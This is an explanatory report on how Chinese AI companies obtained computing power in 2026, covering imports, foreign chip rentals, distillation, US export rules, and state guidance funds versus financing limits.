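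The next delay came from China. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s but stopped in early March because the Chinese government had not approved the imports. It moved the factory capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, for which it had firm American orders. In mid-March Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had the Chinese approvals and would restart production. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

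The first sizeable batches of Nvidia H200s arrived in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow.

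The regulators did let companies ship H200s to Hong Kong, probably the only place that suited both governments. American regulators required buyers to use the chips inside China, which under American export law includes Hong Kong, while Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland. But Hong Kong didn't have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

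In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that Nvidia also left these sales out of its next forecast.

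$2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, or fewer if some of the money went on servers and cables. That is 3 percent of McGuire's estimate of three million, and fewer than the US would have let ByteDance alone buy. Anyone who invested in early 2026 because of the H200 decision was mostly disappointed.

### Renting in other countries

Foreign data centres mattered much more. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a Chinese company. The company could then send its data over the internet, train a model there and copy the finished parameters back to China. Sending a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

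Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation. A company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, but prefer other countries because American authorities can gather information more easily at home.

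Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy. The US prohibited selling Chinese customers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to its Hopper generation. But it set no limit on how many Blackwells a Chinese customer could use through a cloud service, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026. Under guidance from the BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, chips for a company headquartered in China needed an American licence wherever the company put them. A Chinese company therefore couldn't freely buy Blackwells for its own subsidiary in Thailand, but it could rent them from a Thai company.

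According to the same article, the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is unknown. An October 2026 study by IFP estimated that foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press). The estimate predates US restrictions on such rentals.

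### How much computing power the sources add up to

Some chips also reach Chinese companies illegally. Buyers and sellers hide these deals, so any count is largely guesswork. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

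The table converts the other sources to the same unit, the computing power of an H100. It counts all of Huawei's 2025 chips as 910Cs. According to IDC, other Chinese designers together sold slightly more chips than Huawei that year. The upper figure for these designers in 2025 therefore assumes that each of their chips was as powerful as Huawei's, and the upper figure for 2026 assumes that their total computing power matches Huawei's.

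| Source | Added in 2025, in H100s | Added in 2026, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | About 600,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | Up to 640,000 | Up to 880,000 |
| Nvidia chips sold in China | About 370,000 | About 90,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Unknown | Unknown |

These add up to between 1.9 million and 3.5 million H100s over the two years. If foreign data centres supplied a quarter of the total by the end of 2026, on the way to IFP's third, the lower figure implies about 650,000 rented H100s. If they already supplied a third, the higher figure implies 1.7 million. This range is wide and could easily be wrong, but it is hard to improve on because neither the data centres nor their customers publish figures.

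Counting rented chips, but not smuggled chips or those from before 2025, Chinese companies would have had the equivalent of 2.6 million to 5.2 million H100s. Huawei's output in 2026 is only a sixth to a third of that. The view is right that Chinese AI companies had far more computing power than Huawei's production alone would suggest.

Chinese companies may have been short of computing power even though they could rent and import it. China's supply from two years of production, imports and renting equals 11 to 23 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

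### Models that use part of themselves

Developers can also reduce the computing power a model needs. A common design called a mixture of experts divides the model's parameters into many groups, or "experts". For each fragment of text, a small component called a router scores the groups and sends the fragment through only the few that score highest, so the others do no computation on it. During training, developers correct the router if it keeps choosing the same groups, because the rest would learn very little.

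The rule of thumb for training then applies only to the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each fragment, and learns from 15 trillion fragments, needs

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁴ calculations.

That is a twentieth of what it would need if it used every parameter each time, and half of what the smaller 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs. Answering questions also takes less computing power, in the same proportion.

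The design saves a lot of calculation but no high-bandwidth memory. The router may choose any group for the next fragment, so the computer has to keep all trillion parameters ready in fast memory. This is unfortunate for Chinese companies, because high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's production more than any other part.

Other methods reduce the demand on memory. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the space required, with some loss of accuracy. Companies can also process many users' requests together, so the chip reads each parameter from memory once for the whole batch. Popular services gain more from this because they can fill larger batches.

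A smaller model that performs as well as a large one would save both calculation and memory, and Zhipu says it has built one. The Business Times reported that GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and that Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two trillion to three trillion. At one byte per parameter, a copy of GLM-5.4 fits on six H200s, whereas a three-trillion-parameter model needs 22, so Zhipu could run more than three times as many copies on the same chips.

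### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves computing power because copying a good solution takes much less of it than finding one. A model that learns a hard programming task by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts before one works, and every attempt takes computing power. A developer that distils can get a working solution from a single question because an American company has already done the trial and error.

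People disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers said there was no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

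The better evidence came from Zhipu in November, when the company missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The delay was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to a news agency report in The Business Times that cited a person familiar with the matter. Zhipu did not comment. If the account is right, Zhipu relied on American models enough that difficulty distilling them helped delay its own.

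This kind of supply can also stop suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Fable and another top model, Mythos, after the US government imposed export controls on them (reported in Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*).

### Quality and cost of the 2026 models

Chinese companies built strong models in 2026 despite the shortage. ChinaTechNews.com wrote that Kimi K3 had "rattled Silicon Valley" in July, and The Business Times describes their ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost as a key advantage. Chang found that the companies kept competing on price even as their models passed a trillion parameters.

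K3's quality and the low prices may have causes other than efficiency. If Kratsios was right about the GB300s, K3's quality came partly from some of Nvidia's best chips. A company may also charge low prices because it is willing to lose money. Zhipu still could not meet demand after raising its prices, which suggests that efficiency had not ended its shortage.

CNAS found that more efficient models had not reduced total demand for computing power, because use grew faster than efficiency. Chinese companies also used some of the computing power they saved to build bigger models. Alibaba's models passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 and DeepSeek's did in April 2026, while Zhipu was aiming for three trillion by the end of the year.

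Efficiency also lowers Chinese companies' costs more than it improves their position against American rivals. American companies can use a mixture of experts too, and they have more chips to run it on. Suppose an American company has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one, and both find a method that halves the calculations needed. Both can then do twice as much as before, so the American company can still do ten times as much as the Chinese one. Efficiency narrows the gap only if the Chinese company finds better methods than its rivals and they are slow to copy them.

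### The rule of 19 November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the rule's limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

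The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that gives an H200 a score of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s.

The limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips between them. The limit restricts training much more than the running of finished models. With 758 H200s, a company would need more than eleven months to train a 100-billion-parameter model that ten thousand could train in 26 days. The same 758 chips could hold more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model and run them all day to answer users' questions.

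The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the receiving company is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Platform companies can therefore keep using foreign chips for one of their largest existing businesses.

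James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, saw no effect from the chip shortage on the company's cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. He said Tencent could run them with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Martin Lau, the president, said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. According to Chan Ho-him, Lau also told analysts that every Chinese company would have less advanced computing power, no matter when it had started renting or building abroad.

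Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53 percent in the July to September quarter to between 30 and 45 percent, before recovering to 50 percent or more by 2028. Starting from quarterly revenue of 61 billion yuan, the slowdown would leave revenue 5 billion to 14 billion yuan a quarter lower after one year than if growth had stayed at 53 percent. Wu said that Alibaba's own T-Head chips could already train very large models, but he expected production to increase substantially only in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba therefore faces at least several months in which it may lose rented chips before it has enough of its own.

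Moonshot expects more serious trouble. It usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times' source that this could become twelve months or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. If training a model takes a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the time means that Moonshot would lose half its supply. But some of the six months must go to work that doesn't depend on chips, so the foreign share is probably more than half.

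The rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to the person who described its difficulties with distillation. That is surprising because the cloud suppliers Zhipu had disclosed were all Chinese. Either some of them were serving Zhipu from data centres abroad, or Zhipu had found foreign suppliers since its listing.

These forecasts support the claim that Chinese companies had far more computing power than Chinese factories supplied, since the companies would otherwise have had little to lose. They also show how insecure that computing power was. The investors of January 2026 were right about how much of it the companies could use that year, but they were paying for profits many years away, and the US government could withdraw a large part of it at three months' notice.

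By late November some Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The fall may have begun before the rule, but a loss of Chinese demand would push the price down. American companies may end up renting the same chips for less.

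## The view that state policy drives the money

On this view, much of the money in Chinese AI may have come from investors who were following the Chinese government's priorities rather than seeking profit. They would have had good reason to do so whether or not the companies they backed could get chips. Anyone investing for profit ought to worry about a business that a foreign government can cut off from its rented chips.

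Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (August 2026) makes the fullest case that state policy drives the money. It draws on several weeks of interviews in China with private investors, start-up employees and former employees of state-owned companies. Wang agrees that Chinese AI looks like a bubble, with valuations growing faster than revenue and money crowding into a few fields. But she thinks government funds can produce this pattern without the excited investors that bubbles usually need, because officials, fund managers and founders all gain by moving into whatever field the government has just named.

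Humanoid robots are a good example. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines in which it called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities followed with their own plans and funds, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Start-ups in robotics and related fields raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, according to Wang. A robot maker can spend much of its money on motors, joints and assembly, so a shortage of AI chips did little to hold this investment back.

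A co-author of the political scientist Meg Rithmire, writing for Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, similarly argues that central guidance passes down through local governments and that an "investor-state" moves capital into companies that put AI to use. The same author thinks American export controls created a sense of urgency in China. The timing of one fund fits this view. According to Wang, the government set up its AI industry fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. A shortage can therefore increase state investment, because the government wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

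### How state money replaced foreign money

Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed China's first internet giants. Wang reports that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Tng and George's percentages for AI alone are far lower, but they also fell by about three-fifths from their peak to 2023. President Biden ordered the American rule on outbound investment in August 2023, and many foreign firms split off their Chinese businesses or left before it took effect in January 2025. Funds raised in dollars made up nearly 14 percent of new Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1 percent by early 2025.

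Private Chinese investors could not take over. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth management products that had supplied most of their money. The government then cracked down on technology companies, a campaign that the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) dates from 2020 to late 2022. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour. They also made app stores remove the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had listed in New York and later had to delist. The DiDi case especially hurt venture investors, because American listings had been their usual way to get their money back.

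By 2024 venture funds were raising less than at almost any time in the previous decade, and state investors supplied 82 percent of the new money. Jin Yuhang runs a venture firm in Sichuan whose backers used to be mostly private. In Caixin's *Venture Capital in China flounders as state takes over (Part 1)* (2025), Jin said that 90 percent of the firm's backers now represented state capital, and that the job felt like being "Minister of Investment Promotion".

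The 82 percent is a share, which can rise without any extra state money. For example, if state investors put in 41 billion yuan one year and private investors put in 59 billion, the state's share is 41 percent. If private investment falls to 9 billion the next year and state investment stays the same, the state's share doubles to 82 percent.

A similar pattern may have continued into 2025. Government contributions to funds more than doubled in the first quarter, to 418.8 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift* (2025). But the third national chip fund alone promised 224 billion of that. Without it, government contributions would have been about 195 billion yuan, slightly less than a year earlier, so the whole increase apparently went to chips.

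### From a national fund to a company

In an ordinary venture fund, outside investors supply the money and a professional manager chooses the companies. A guidance fund adds the state as an investor, often at several levels. The national venture fund of December 2025 works in four steps:

1. The central government puts money into a national fund company.
2. The fund company invests in three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the south coast.
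3. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds, typically run by private venture firms. Officials expect more than 600 of them, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).
4. The sub-funds buy shares in companies.

Officials hope to turn 100 billion yuan into nearly 1 trillion by letting other investors join along the way. Wang puts the registered size of the regional funds at 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, for a total of between 107 billion and 124 billion, barely more than the central government's contribution. Nearly all of the other 900 billion would have to come from investors in the sub-funds or in the companies.

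Much of that may be state money too. Officials call the outside contribution "social capital", a term that also covers state-owned companies and state banks, according to a translator's note to the General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025). *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) reports that private investors had supplied only 15 percent of the capital in 235 guidance funds that auditors examined in 2016.

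The state can attract private investors by taking losses first. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes a widely used arrangement in which private investors get better terms when a fund pays out. For example, if the state puts 40 million yuan into a sub-fund, private investors put in 60 million, and the sub-fund returns only 70 million, the state absorbs the entire 30 million loss.

| Investor | Paid in | Returned if they share losses equally | Returned if private investors come first |
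|---|---|---|---|
| State | 40 million | 28 million | 10 million |
| Private | 60 million | 42 million | 60 million |

Under the second set of terms, the private investors lose nothing even if the fund loses 30 percent. So they can sensibly join a fund they would otherwise refuse, and this is probably the clearest way that policy could separate investment from expected profit.

State money may also act as a signal to private investors. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by Stanford University's SCCEI of research by Beraja and colleagues, counts 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private venture investors by 2023. The government invested first in 71 percent of them. Government funds have instructions to invest early, so they would often come first even if private investors weren't following them. Better evidence of a signal is that private money was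 more likely to follow a direct investment from a firm's hometown government, especially if the firm had little software to show. Private investors seem to have assumed that local officials knew something about the firm.

### How twenty years become three to five

The national fund has a life of 20 years. The people further down the chain have much less time.

Local officials change posts every three to five years, and they want results before their next review. Graylin and colleagues write that the officials' superiors look for jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation and social stability. Many local funds therefore require a company they invest in to spend a multiple of that investment locally. A fund that puts in 20 million yuan at a ratio of 1.5, for example, expects the company to invest 30 million yuan in the area. The company may open an office or a small factory it doesn't need,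 and it has less money left for research.

Guizhou, a poor province in the southwest, shows what happens when the official leaves. Its governor from 2013, Chen Min'er, promoted it as a centre for data storage, and in 2016 the provincial capital set up a fund that was supposed to attract 100 billion to 150 billion yuan. Chen moved to another post in July 2017. Wei and colleagues found no record of any investment by the fund up to 2021. They explain that successors prefer to start their own funds.

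Private fund managers are in a hurry too, because their own investors want their money back. They protect themselves with buy-back clauses, which require a company to repurchase an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing by a set date. If a fund invests 100 million yuan at 8 percent interest and the company hasn't listed after five years, the company owes the fund 147 million. Wang says that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals have such a clause, while Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) says more than 90 percent. Both say that about two-thirds of the clauses make the founder personally liable.

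Investors often find it easier to pursue founders than companies for redemption payments. Before a company can buy back its shares, it must reduce its capital, which requires notifying creditors and getting shareholders to agree. ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals* notes that founders of struggling companies are the least willing to cooperate with this process, and that courts generally uphold redemption clauses against founders personally. Investors have pursued founders' personal assets and put those who can't pay on a national blacklist of debtors. Under a court guideline, investors should also use their redemption right within six months, which gives each a reason to demand payment before the others do.

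The clauses still recover little money. Investors won over 80 percent of the cases that one Shanghai law firm examined in 2024, but few got everything they were owed, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). The clauses work better as a threat, because a founder who could lose a home if the company doesn't list has a strong reason to list as soon as the stock market is open to new listings, regardless of the chip supply.

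The central government has tried to lengthen these horizons. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council barred governments from setting up funds to lure companies to their area and encouraged them to reduce local spending conditions. Xinhua reported that the new national fund has no such conditions. But the penalty for other funds that impose them is small. The government introduced a scoring system for funds in January 2026. A fund earns three points out of 100 for demanding no local spending, and none of the three if it demands more than 1.5 times its investment, according to *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026), a study by the credit rating agency Lianhe Ratings.

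### Whether state investors ignored profit

The same scoring system is good evidence for Wang's side. It gives 60 percent of the marks to policy goals and 30 percent to putting industries in suitable places, which leaves at most 10 percent for financial returns. Helping to solve a "chokepoint" problem in one field, such as chips, earns three points, so a shortage makes investing in that field more attractive to a state fund manager. These rules are too recent to explain the money raised in 2025, but according to Wei and colleagues, the 2018 rules already gave half the marks to policy goals.

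Lianhe Ratings, however, criticises state funds for caring too much about short-term returns and for crowding into companies that are about to list. Yue (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits*, reports the same complaint about how governments judged their funds. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that state investors keep even stricter accounts than market-driven ones because officials want to avoid being accused of losing public money. A state fund that buys into an AI developer shortly before its listing is doing what a private investor would do, and it will care whether that developer can get computing power.

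KrASIA also argues that public capital works alongside private investors and has not replaced them. Wei and colleagues provide the best figures for doubting the state's reach. Of 1,849 guidance funds in 2021, only 26 percent had raised their target amount, and about two-thirds had made no investments. Leading private firms avoided the funds because they could raise money elsewhere without the funds' conditions. These figures predate the AI boom, and the funds have since become better at raising money. By the end of 2024, investors had promised 62 percent of the funds' total target, by Wang's figures.

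The bigger problem for Wang's argument is that most of the money for AI never passed through venture funds. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the three state-owned telecoms companies and other large firms to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News. PitchBook counted $10.5 billion of venture investment in Chinese AI that year. Even if the state supplied 82 percent of that, its share would be $8.6 billion, about an eighth of what the large companies were expected to invest. Some of that larger sum was also state money, invested through the telecoms companies, but Alibaba alone accounted for about a quarter of the total.

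The new national fund also could not have done much for the January listings. It favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in each, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). That maximum is about 1 percent of what Zhipu raised.

The state may have had more influence on DeepSeek. Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned and attribute its valuation to its standing as a national champion and the expectation of state support. If so, private investors paid more because of state policy, and they would have been less worried about a shortage of chips. But firms that planned to expand abroad often resisted selling shares to the government, because state ownership could hurt them in foreign markets.

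### Idle data centres during a chip shortage

State policy had a more visible effect on data centres. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 new projects between late 2023 and early 2024, Sixth Tone reported. At least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Many had few customers. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, reported that use was as low as 20 to 30 percent and that more than 100 projects were cancelled in 2024. TechRadar reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle, citing *MIT Technology Review*, which took the estimate from Chinese local publications.

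China could have too many data centres and too few chips at the same time, because a data centre is useful to an AI developer only if it has the right chips, enough of them, and a good connection to the developer's other computers and customers.

Location was one problem. In 2021 the government announced a plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which encouraged data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, to serve eastern cities. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said that idle centres tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for most customers, according to The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). Light in an optical cable takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back. A chatbot user won't notice that delay, but chips that train a model together exchange results many times a second, so at that distance they would be idle much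 of the time.

The small size of the centres matters for the same reason. If ten cities each build a centre with 500 H200s, they have 5,000 in total. Linked in one place, those chips could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 53 days, but a single centre would need almost a year and a half.

Local centres bought a variety of Nvidia and Chinese chips that often worked poorly together, because software for one kind doesn't run on another without changes. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* lists these differences, along with the delay in sending data over long distances, as the main obstacles to pooling the idle capacity.

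Operators had also expected demand for rented chips to keep growing, but for a while it fell. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models. Many of their developers later gave up and no longer needed to rent chips for training.

These reports date from late 2024 to the summer of 2025. The use of Chinese AI models more than tripled in the second half of 2025, so some of the empty centres have probably filled up since. In July 2025 the state planning agency was reviewing the sector, and the industry ministry was working with the state telecoms companies to connect the centres so that they could sell spare computing power, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). If large stocks of good chips had still been unused in early 2026, Zhipu would hardly have needed to raise prices to hold back demand.

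Officials had reasons to build data centres that had little to do with AI customers. The centres count as local investment, and the current national energy plan treats them as buyers for China's renewable power, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). But they won't absorb much of it. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts data centres at 1.68 percent of China's electricity use, rising to 3 percent by 2030.

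Developing Telecoms reported that the central government invested 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in data centres in 2024, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. Zhang's figures imply that large companies invested 310 billion yuan in AI that year, so the central government's investment was about 8 percent of theirs. Local governments also spent money on data centres, so the total waste is unknown. The centres used up some AI chips that developers could have used better.

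### Waste, or the price of building an industry

Critics see all this as waste. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said the rush to build similar models had squandered resources, especially computing power. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, which summarises a field experiment by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, warns that state-linked investors may fail to attract the best firms. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds do tend to back AI firms with weaker software than the firms private funds choose, but that the government-backed firms' software output then grew faster.

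Wang mentions that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed in two years, which is probably not alarming. Beraja and colleagues traced government money to 1.4 million "AI-related" firms. If the two counts use similar definitions, fewer than 6 percent closed, which is low for young companies. The low rate also suggests that many of the firms had little to do with AI.

Wang answers that the policy works through this waste, and the main precedent is the electric car. Subsidies and tax breaks helped about 500 Chinese electric car companies start up between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 400 of them closed once the subsidies began to shrink, and their investors lost their money. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply enough to compete anywhere, which gave the government the industry it wanted. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-powered cars, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million.

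Wang sees AI going the same way. Competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent, use grew quickly, and the companies are now looking for customers abroad.

Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* doubts the comparison between AI and electric cars or solar panels. It says planners had an obvious glut to deal with in those industries, whereas it isn't clear what worries them about AI. On this account, optimism was lifting the AI sector while officials tried to restrain competition, which is hard to explain if officials were driving the investment.

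A more basic weakness of the comparison is that China could make its own batteries, the most important part of an electric car, but its factories can't quickly increase the supply of advanced chips. CATL, the world's largest maker of lithium-ion batteries, received money from guidance funds itself, and orders from new car companies let battery factories expand and cut their costs. New AI developers have to compete for a limited supply of chips, so subsidizing them may only make chips more expensive.

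Chinese AI models became much cheaper while developers had computing power to spare, but Zhipu raised its prices when it ran short. This doesn't fit the comparison with a price war among carmakers, where demand doesn't normally exceed production and push prices up.

Part of the precedent could still apply. When a developer closes, other companies can rent the chips it was using, so the remaining developers could each train larger models. This seems to be happening. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models at the Shanghai conference in 2026 than the hundred or more of a year before. Exports also don't require Chinese chips if foreign users download a model and run it on their own computers. Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in March 2026, according to Wang. But developers earn nothing directly from free downloads, unlike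 BYD, which is paid for every car it sells.

The state has also been trying since 2014 to do for chips what it did for batteries. The first phase of the national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, more than its target. Wei and colleagues count it among the most successful guidance funds, with a return of 125 percent by 2019. It helped build up SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Two larger phases followed, but advanced chips were still scarce in 2026.

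## Whether chips or money was the tighter limit

The fifth view is that China's AI companies were short of money as well as chips, even though state funds were eager to pay for Chinese chips. It holds that the sums that looked large in February 2026 were small compared with the cost of the work, and that many companies would have run out of cash even if they could have bought any chips they wanted.

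The fullest case for this is *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, which the American research firm Rhodium Group published in September 2026. The report surveyed 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state telecoms companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and four independent data centre operators. It forecast that capital spending on AI would rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), after growing 33 percent in 2025. That would still be only 15 to 20 percent of the American level, which the report put at around $800 billion.

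Rhodium Group describes all 13 companies in its sample as listed, though Huawei isn't. It also names ByteDance, which isn't one of the 13, as the largest contributor to the increase, so the total must cover more companies than the survey did. Still, the total is close to an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's, which expected China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moody's expected the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026.

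Rhodium Group accepts that chips were short but argues that money also limited spending. AI brings in far less than the companies spend on it, so the platform companies pay for it with profits from shopping, advertising and games. Those profits depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing slowly. According to 虎嗅's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the study, 57 percent of the big cloud companies' revenue in 2025 was tied to consumption in China. Companies can cover the difference with share sales and bank loans, but a weak stock market would make shares harder to sell. Rhodium Group also expects the state to keep funding chips rather than model developers.

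Wright went further in November when the *New York Times* asked about chips and money, saying that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*).

### What DeepSeek could not afford

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to agree. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the largest then available, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan it was raising. The remark comes from a leaked transcript, which an investor in the funding round confirmed to 李 and 温 (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, 2026). But in the same meeting, Liang also said that a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from building bigger models.

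Both statements can be true, because the shortage of chips has made them very expensive. Liang estimated that the training would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. On Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, sellers were asking nearly $3 million for a server with eight B300s, close relatives of the GB300, as Stan reported. That is about eight times the American price. Fifty thousand chips fill 6,250 such servers, which would cost

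6,250 × $3 million = about $18.8 billion in China

6,250 × $375,000 = about $2.3 billion in the United States.

DeepSeek's round brought in $7.4 billion. That would have paid for the chips three times over at the American price, but for only two-fifths of them at the Chinese one. (Goofish sellers could never have supplied thousands of servers anyway.)

DeepSeek could afford Huawei's chips. At $8,000 to $20,000 each, 200,000 would have cost between $1.6 billion and $4 billion. But 200,000 chips is almost a fifth of the 950s that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. A version of the transcript on 虎嗅 puts DeepSeek's supply from Huawei at about 16,000 chips, though it came with a warning that it might contain errors.

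Liang's complaint about money was therefore largely about chips. Some of the problem would have remained even with plenty of chips, since Liang added that DeepSeek could not afford to run such a model even if it managed to build the cluster. The company would also have needed money for buildings, electricity and the experiments before a final training run.

### Telling the two limits apart

A company can't buy more computing power than it can pay for, or more than sellers will let it have:

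computing power bought = the smaller of (money ÷ price) and (supply on offer).

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical company in each of two years. It assumes that computing power equal to one H100 costs 200,000 yuan, including a share of the building's cost.

| | Chips are the limit | Money is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 60 billion yuan | 90 billion yuan |
| What the budget would buy | 300,000 H100s | 450,000 H100s |
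| What sellers offer | 100,000 H100s | 600,000 H100s |
| What the company buys | 100,000 H100s | 450,000 H100s |
| Money left over | 40 billion yuan | None |
| Effect of another 10 billion yuan | None | 50,000 more H100s |
| Effect of another 50,000 H100s on offer | 50,000 more H100s | None |

Unspent money is a good sign that chips are the limit, but a company that spends its whole budget may also be limited by chips. If other buyers bid the price of an H100 up to 600,000 yuan in the first year, the company spends all 60 billion yuan and still gets only 100,000 of them. Its accounts then look like those of a company that has run out of money.

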